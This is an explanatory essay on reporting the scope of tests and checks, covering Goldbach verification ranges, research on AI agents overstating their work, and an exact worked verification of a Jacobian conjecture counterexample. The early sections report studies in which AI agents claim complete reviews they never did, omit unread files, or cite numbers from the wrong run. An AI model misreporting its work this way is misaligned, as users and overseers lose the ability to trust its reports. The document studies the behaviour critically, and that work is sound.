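
It is fine to test a sample and report it as one. In 1998 the mathematician Herman te Riele and colleagues tested the Goldbach conjecture on samples of even numbers as large as about 10³⁰⁰, according to Science News' *Prime conjecture verified to new heights*. Their paper, *New Experimental Results Concerning the Goldbach Conjecture*, gives the exact intervals, such as every even number from 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁵ + 10⁸, so readers can tell that the tests did not cover the whole range.

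### How often agents overstate their work

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurately agents report what they have done. Its benchmark, OverclaimBench, asks an agent to review a set of files. In one of its five scenarios, the files are mathematical proofs that need vetting before sign-off. All the files fit in the model's context window, and the prompt asks the agent to report how it scoped its review.

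The researchers recorded which files each agent opened, and counted a file as read if the agent saw even one line found only in that file. By this lenient standard, agents still left at least one file unread in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. A model then compared the final report in each of these 774 incomplete runs with the record:

| What the agent reported | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
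| It had read everything | 409 | 52.8% |
| Nothing about the unread files | 213 | 27.5% |
| It had not read everything | 152 | 19.6% |

The first two rows show that the report misled the reader in 80.4% of the incomplete runs. The rate ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Models also misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 seldom claimed to have read everything, but in about two thirds of its incomplete runs it didn't mention that it hadn't.

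The researchers had planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. Agents that admitted they had not opened every file missed 77%, but their readers at least knew the review was incomplete.

OverclaimBench measures file review, so it bears on test reports only by analogy. An agent that opens 12 of 20 files and reports a full review resembles one that tests 40 numbers and reports a result for every number. But the agents in the benchmark had a record of the files they had opened, while the author of a test may not realize that the test is narrower than the claim. Smyth and colleagues also made the scenarios demanding because simpler ones didn't reliably produce overclaiming, so the rates on everyday tasks may be lower.

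Developers track this problem in their *system cards*, the documents they publish about a model's behaviour and risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic's cards for the Claude 5 models score "false completion claims", and Anthropic acknowledges in the Opus 5 card that the model can pass on unverified claims from a subagent, another model instance that it has given part of a task. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding.

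OpenAI has also tried to train the behaviour away. It blamed false claims by an earlier model, o3, on graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It then trained on impossible tasks and rewarded the model for admitting failure. The GPT-5.6 models, released after that change, still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete runs in OverclaimBench. We can't tell how much the training helped without a version that skipped it.

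### What the harness should print

An assistant can also overclaim because its tools gave it incomplete information. In *Who Verifies the Tools?*, Jeffries (2026) found this problem in a research assistant for a historical archive. When the assistant searched for documents from 1920, the search tool returned at most 20 and began its output with "Found 20 document(s)", although the archive held 4,772. Another tool reported that it had searched the "FULL text" of a document after reading only the first million characters.

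Jeffries gave three models the same search results with the original wording and with repaired wording that included the missing details. The table shows how often their answers made claims that the results couldn't support:

| Missing from the original wording | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Part of the text went unsearched | 100% | 8% |
| The list of results was incomplete | 62% | 0% |
| A page number was only an estimate | 100% | 20% |
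| An ID belonged to a document, not to a page scan | 100% | 94% |

The wording also affected models reviewing the answers. For the first three problems, Jeffries wrote 30 false answers and showed each to three models, along with the tool's output. The models accepted the false answer in all 90 cases with the original wording and rejected it in all 90 with the repaired wording. A second model that sees only "ALL TESTS PASSED" may be no better than the first at spotting a narrow test.

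The cases came from faults that Jeffries already knew about, so the percentages don't show how common such faults are. The repaired wording also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a word was absent from the document, and these may account for some of the improvement.

For a harness, the lesson is to replace "ALL TESTS PASSED" with a description of what ran. This one tests Goldbach's conjecture up to a million:

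```python
from sympy import primerange

N = 1_000_000
primes = list(primerange(2, N))
prime_set = set(primes)

tested, failures = [], []
for n in range(4, N + 1, 2):
    if not any(n - p in prime_set for p in primes):
        failures.append(n)
    tested.append(n)

print("Property: n is a sum of two primes (exact integers)")
print(f"Tested: {len(tested):,} even numbers, {tested[0]:,} to {tested[-1]:,}")
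print("Failures:", failures[:3] or "none")
print(f"Not tested: even numbers above {tested[-1]:,}")
```

It prints:

```
Property: n is a sum of two primes (exact integers)
Tested: 499,999 even numbers, 4 to 1,000,000
Failures: none
Not tested: even numbers above 1,000,000
```

There are 499,999 even numbers in that range, so the program skipped none. The count and endpoints come from the run, so they change if someone shortens the loop. The "Property" line is fixed text and could still be wrong, like the last line of the program for n² + n + 41, so someone has to compare it with the code.

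When a tool called proof-engine tests the same conjecture to the same bound, it records the bound and the absence of counterexamples but gives the verdict as "UNDETERMINED", so another program that reads only the verdict won't treat the run as a proof.

The last row of Jeffries's table shows that a label isn't always enough. Models kept using document numbers as scan numbers even when the output labeled them correctly, and Jeffries concluded that the software itself has to enforce the difference. In a harness, the assistant can similarly make the program stop with an error if it skipped any cases.

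### Which run produced the number

A report can also give a number from the wrong run. Suppose an assistant tests 10,000 cases, finds a mistake in the comparison, fixes it and then runs only 1,000 cases to save time. If it reports that 10,000 cases passed the corrected test, it describes a run that never took place.

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, found many errors of this kind in research papers written by AI agents. They checked 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand against the agents' own files and found 53 results without proper support. Of these, 47 did appear in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, they estimated this share at 81%. One paper reported a standard deviation as an average error. Another reported an "overhead multiplier" of 1.57, which matched only a line recording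 that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

Searching the files for a reported number catches few of these errors. Such a search accepted 87–95% of the unsupported numbers, because most of them appeared in the files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend asking which run produced the number. To make this question easy to answer, the assistant can save each run's output with its inputs and code version, and copy the figures in its report from that file. After changing the harness, it should treat earlier results as results of the old harness.

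A number may be right even if someone can't trace it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built an automatic checker that confirmed a number only when it found a clearly matching source. People could trace 78 of the 85 numbers it confirmed, but they could also trace most of the numbers it didn't confirm. Rerunning a small harness is usually the simplest way to resolve the doubt.

### Whether readers take any notice

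Someone who asks whether a formula is right may not want a paragraph about test ranges. People skip routine disclaimers, and opening a report with several of them makes the answer harder to find. Training may also discourage disclosure. Smyth and colleagues suggest, but didn't test, that people who rate a model's answers may prefer a report of complete work to one with an acknowledged gap.

There is little evidence about human readers. Jeffries used only models as readers. Students who used LeanSide often caught silent repairs by reading the exact statement, but they paid less attention to steps the tool had marked green.

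The Goldbach papers suggest that where a limit is stated affects whether later authors repeat it. They routinely repeat the bound of 4 × 10¹⁸, which is in the title of the record paper. The limit for double-checking is lower and appears further down the project's web page, and Llorente-Saguer's introduction mentions only the higher one. Similarly, proof-engine's report on the conjecture repeats Gosar and colleagues' claim to have verified it beyond four quintillion, without mentioning how few numbers they listed.

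So the objection is a good reason to put the scope in the main sentence rather than in a separate caveat. The assistant can write, "Every even number from 4 to 1,000,000 is a sum of two primes." This is a few words longer than "Your conjecture passed all the tests I ran", and anyone who quotes it will quote the range too.

A large range can still mislead, since many people would take a billion successful cases as proof. Pólya's conjecture holds for more than 900 million cases before it fails. The assistant should therefore say briefly that the claim is still unproved. It can omit general advice such as "further testing may be needed". The code version and the number of digits can stay in the saved output, and the assistant should mention them only if they affect the answer.

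## One claim checked from start to finish: a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge posted three polynomials on X and announced that they disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a problem from 1939. According to Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*, he thanked the mathematician Akhil Mathew for suggesting the problem and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 for working on it during the World Cup final. The polynomials define a map F that turns three numbers (x, y, z) into three others (A, B, C):

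- A = (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- B = y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- C = 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The post also claimed that the Jacobian determinant of F is −2 and that F sends three different points to the same output, (−1/4, 0, 0). One of the points is (0, 0, −1/4), and the other two are (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2).

All of this is true, but it looked unlikely. Tao (2026), in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample*, finds that up to 1,329 coefficients must vanish for the determinant to be constant, while a polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients. Models whose training data ended before July had also been trained on text that described the conjecture as a famous open problem. When Cook, in *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, asked Claude what mathematicians had believed before the counterexample, Claude replied that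 nobody had found a counterexample.

The blogger minimaxir (2026) gave the claim to 14 models without web search, presenting the map as his own discovery. Seven confirmed the claim, and five rejected it, wrongly arguing that the determinant isn't constant. Claude Opus 4.8 asked for more information, and MiniMax M3 ran out of space before it answered. A model that rejects the claim on these grounds should be able to name a point where the determinant isn't −2, and calculating the determinant exactly at that point would show the mistake.

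### Two things to check

The *Jacobian matrix* of F is a 3 × 3 table of derivatives, which give the rate at which each output changes with each input. Its determinant measures how much F stretches volume near a point, and a negative sign means that F also reverses orientation, as a mirror does. If the determinant isn't zero at a point, F is one-to-one close to that point. The conjecture concerns whether this local property, holding everywhere, makes F one-to-one as a whole:

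- If a polynomial map from n complex numbers to n complex numbers has a Jacobian determinant that is a nonzero constant, then the map has a polynomial inverse.

A counterexample has to satisfy the condition and violate the conclusion. F is visibly a polynomial map, which leaves two statements to test:

1. The Jacobian determinant of F is −2 at every point.
2. Two different inputs have the same output.

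The second statement rules out any inverse, polynomial or not, because an inverse would have to send one output back to two inputs. A map can easily satisfy one statement without the other. The map (x, y, −2z) has determinant −2 everywhere but is one-to-one. The map (x², y, z) sends (1, 0, 0) and (−1, 0, 0) to the same point, but its determinant is 2x, which isn't constant.

### Three harnesses that miss the claim

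Suppose the assistant writes a function `jacobian_det` for the determinant and tests it like this:

```python
for _ in range(1000):
    p = [random.uniform(-1, 1) for _ in range(3)]
    assert jacobian_det(*p) != 0
```

This tests whether the determinant is nonzero at 1,000 real points, which is a much weaker condition than being constant. The map (x², y, z) would pass too, because its determinant, 2x, is zero only at x = 0, and a random draw almost never picks that value. If the assistant then checked for two inputs with the same output, it would wrongly report that (x², y, z) disproves the Jacobian conjecture.

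Proving that the determinant is nonzero at every real point wouldn't be enough either. *Global injectivity and real Jacobian conjecture in ℝⁿ* (Hu, Llibre and Tang, 2026) describes a separate conjecture, formulated by Randall in 1983, that a polynomial map from n real numbers to n real numbers is one-to-one if its determinant is never zero. Pinchuk refuted that conjecture in 1994 with a map in two dimensions. His map would pass the test above, and two of its inputs have the same output, but its determinant varies, so it isn't a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture.

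The two conjectures differ because a non-constant polynomial can be nonzero everywhere in the real numbers. For example, x² + 1 is never zero for real x, but it is zero when x is the imaginary number i. Every non-constant polynomial is zero somewhere in the complex numbers, so a polynomial that is never zero there must be a nonzero constant. A harness that samples only real points therefore has to test that the determinant is constant, not just that it is nonzero at those points.

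A second assistant does compare the determinant with −2, but uses floating point and picks (100, 100, 100) as a demanding input. The determinant of a 3 × 3 matrix is a sum of six products, three of them with their signs reversed. Here the products range in size from about 2.8 × 10²⁷ to 2.9 × 10²⁹, and they cancel to leave −2.

Doubles the size of these products are all multiples of 2³⁹, or about 550 billion, so adding and subtracting the six rounded products gives either 0 or a number at least that large in magnitude. The test can't return −2, and the assistant would wrongly report that the determinant isn't −2. If the assistant loosened the tolerance to a billionth of the largest product, the test could pass, but it would also accept a determinant of 0 or of a trillion.

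With Python integers, the same six products give exactly −2. The assistant has to avoid `numpy.linalg.det`, which converts integers to doubles before computing the determinant. Doubles work reasonably well for inputs between −1 and 1, where no product is larger than a few thousand, but the match is only approximate.

A third assistant proves that the determinant is −2 and reports a counterexample. Its calculation is correct, but it has tested only whether the map meets the conjecture's condition. The map (x, y, −2z) would pass the same test, yet it isn't a counterexample because it has an inverse, which divides the last number by −2.

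### The exact check

This program tests both statements without any rounding. It writes u for 1 + xy, which turns 4 + 3xy into 3u + 1:

```python
from sympy import symbols, Matrix, Rational as R, expand

x, y, z = symbols("x y z")
u = 1 + x*y
F = Matrix([
    u**3*z + y**2*u*(3*u + 1),
    y + 3*x*u**2*z + 3*x*y**2*(3*u + 1),
    2*x - 3*x**2*y - x**3*z,
])
points = [(0, 0, R(-1, 4)),
          (1, R(-3, 2), R(13, 2)),
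          (-1, R(3, 2), R(13, 2))]

assert expand(F.jacobian([x, y, z]).det()) == -2
assert len(set(points)) == 3
for p in points:
    assert tuple(F.subs(dict(zip((x, y, z), p)))) == (R(-1, 4), 0, 0)
```

The first assertion treats x, y and z as symbols, so it covers every complex input. The second is needed because the last would still pass if the same point were listed three times.

If the expansion were too slow, the assistant could evaluate the determinant exactly at random integers instead. The entries in the three rows of the Jacobian matrix have degrees of at most 6, 5 and 3, so the determinant has degree at most 14. If the determinant weren't identically −2, it would still equal −2 at a random point with probability at most 14 in a million, by the Schwartz–Zippel lemma, when each variable is drawn from a million values.

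The shared output is easy to confirm by hand. When x and y are both 0, the outputs are (z, 0, 0), so (0, 0, −1/4) goes to (−1/4, 0, 0). For (1, −3/2, 13/2), both 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy equal −1/2, which gives:

- A = −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4
- B = −3/2 + 39/8 − 27/8 = 0
- C = 2 + 9/2 − 13/2 = 0

The third point needs no new arithmetic, because changing the signs of both x and y leaves A unchanged and reverses the signs of B and C, which are both 0 here.

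### The determinant by hand

Cook calls the determinant a tedious but simple exercise. A substitution makes it short. For x ≠ 0, let v = 1/x and w = y + 1/x. Rewriting z in terms of C and collecting terms gives

A = w² + vw − Cw³ and B = 4w + 2v − 3Cw².

The assistant can now split F into two steps and multiply their determinants:

1. The step from (x, y, z) to (v, w, C) has a triangular matrix, so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries: (−1/x²) × 1 × (−x³) = x.
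2. The step from (v, w, C) to (A, B, C) has determinant w(4 − 6Cw) − 2(2w + v − 3Cw²) = −2v.
3. Their product is −2vx, which is −2 because v = 1/x.

This covers every point with x ≠ 0. The determinant is a polynomial, so it can't jump to another value at x = 0.

The same substitution shows why F isn't one-to-one. Eliminating v from the formulas for A and B leaves

Cw³ − 2w² + Bw − 2A = 0.

For an output with C ≠ 0, this is a cubic equation for w. It usually has three different complex roots, each leading back to a different input. Tao gives a similar explanation of the map, using the fact that a cubic polynomial with three different linear factors can be split into a linear and a quadratic factor in three ways.

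The cubic also gives test cases that weren't in Alpöge's post. For the output (0, −3, 1), the roots are 0, −1 and 3, and the last two lead to the inputs (1/2, −3, 18) and (1/6, −3, −90). Substituting them into the original formulas confirms that both map to (0, −3, 1).

A repeated root gives no input, because v equals half the slope of the cubic at that root. The slope there is 0, but v = 1/x can't be 0. If all three roots coincide, F never produces that output. One example is (1/3, 2, 2/3), where the equation becomes (2/3)(w − 1)³ = 0.

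An assistant overlooked these outputs in a long session that Aragon describes in *One Tiny Map*. It first refused to believe the counterexample, then confirmed it with exact algebra, and later reported that the map "appears surjective", meaning that it seems to reach every possible output. The outputs that the map doesn't reach form a curve, which random points in three-dimensional space practically never hit. Exact algebra later revealed the curve, and the assistant corrected its report. The counterexample was unaffected, since it doesn't depend on whether F reaches every output.

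### Running the controls

As a control that should fail, the assistant can change −3x²y to −2x²y in the third polynomial. At (1, 1, 1), the Jacobian determinant is 378 for the altered map and −2 for the original. SymPy's expansion of the altered determinant contains terms with x, y and z, so the first assertion fails.

Testing only a few hand-picked points might have missed this error. The altered map still has determinant −2 at (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and at every point with x = 0, including the first of the three points in the claim. The zeros hide the error, as they did when the false identity was tested only on 0s and 1s.

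The program stops at the first assertion when it runs on the altered map, so that run doesn't test the last assertion. The map (x, y, −2z) passes the determinant test and reaches the last assertion, where the program stops because the first point goes to (0, 0, 1/2) instead of (−1/4, 0, 0). For a control that should pass, the assistant can multiply A by −1/2 and change the expected values to match. The determinant becomes 1, and all three points go to (1/8, 0, 0).

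### What Isabelle verified

In *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) checked the map in Isabelle, a proof assistant like Lean. They used AI to help write the proofs, but Isabelle checked the final versions.

Their definition of the conjecture's condition puts the quantifiers in the right order. It requires that there is a nonzero number d such that, for every input, the determinant is d. If the quantifiers were swapped, d could depend on the input, and the definition would require only that the determinant is never zero. Pinchuk's map would then satisfy it over the real numbers.

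They define an inverse as a second polynomial map that undoes the first in both directions. From these definitions, Isabelle proves that:

- the determinant of F is −2 at every input;
- the three points are different and have the same output;
- F therefore has no polynomial inverse;
- multiplying A by −1/2 gives a counterexample with determinant 1, which some versions of the conjecture require.

Users of SymPy's `jacobian` method have to trust the matrix it returns. Ramos and colleagues instead define differentiation by the usual rules for sums, products and powers, and prove that the results are the true complex derivatives, which excludes a mistake in those rules. A reader still has to compare the definitions of the map, the condition and the inverse with the original conjecture, but each definition is only a few lines long.

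They also extend the result to every higher dimension by adding numbers that the map leaves unchanged. The determinant stays the same, and two inputs that shared an output still do if their added numbers are equal. *Counterexamples to the Jacobian conjecture in dimensions greater than two* (Gao, 2026) constructs other examples, including maps in four and five dimensions that typically send five to twelve inputs to each output, and checks the identities in exact rational arithmetic.

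It is easy to add a variable to a counterexample, but there is no general way to remove one, so a three-dimensional counterexample doesn't produce a two-dimensional one. In one dimension the conjecture is true, because a polynomial with a constant nonzero derivative is a straight line, ax + b. The two-dimensional case was still open in November 2026, according to *Ramification divisors and twisted Nambu brackets of Keller maps* (2026), and the Isabelle proof does not cover it.

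### The report to the user

If a user brought this map to an assistant now, the assistant could write:

> Your map is a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture in three dimensions. I expanded its Jacobian determinant symbolically and got the constant −2. The points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all go to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the map has no inverse. Adding coordinates that the map leaves unchanged gives a counterexample in every higher dimension. The two-dimensional case was still open in November 2026. Levent Alpöge published this map in July 2026, so the result isn't new.

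The first paragraph needs no warning about further testing, because the two exact calculations settle the claim. The last two sentences depend on a literature search. An assistant without web access should replace them with: "This map doesn't settle the two-dimensional case. I can't check whether that case is still open or whether someone has already published your map."

If the assistant had evaluated the determinant at three random integer points instead of expanding it, it would have had to change its sentence about the determinant: "The determinant was exactly −2 at three random integer points. If it weren't −2 everywhere, the chance of getting −2 at all three points would be less than 3 in 10¹⁵."
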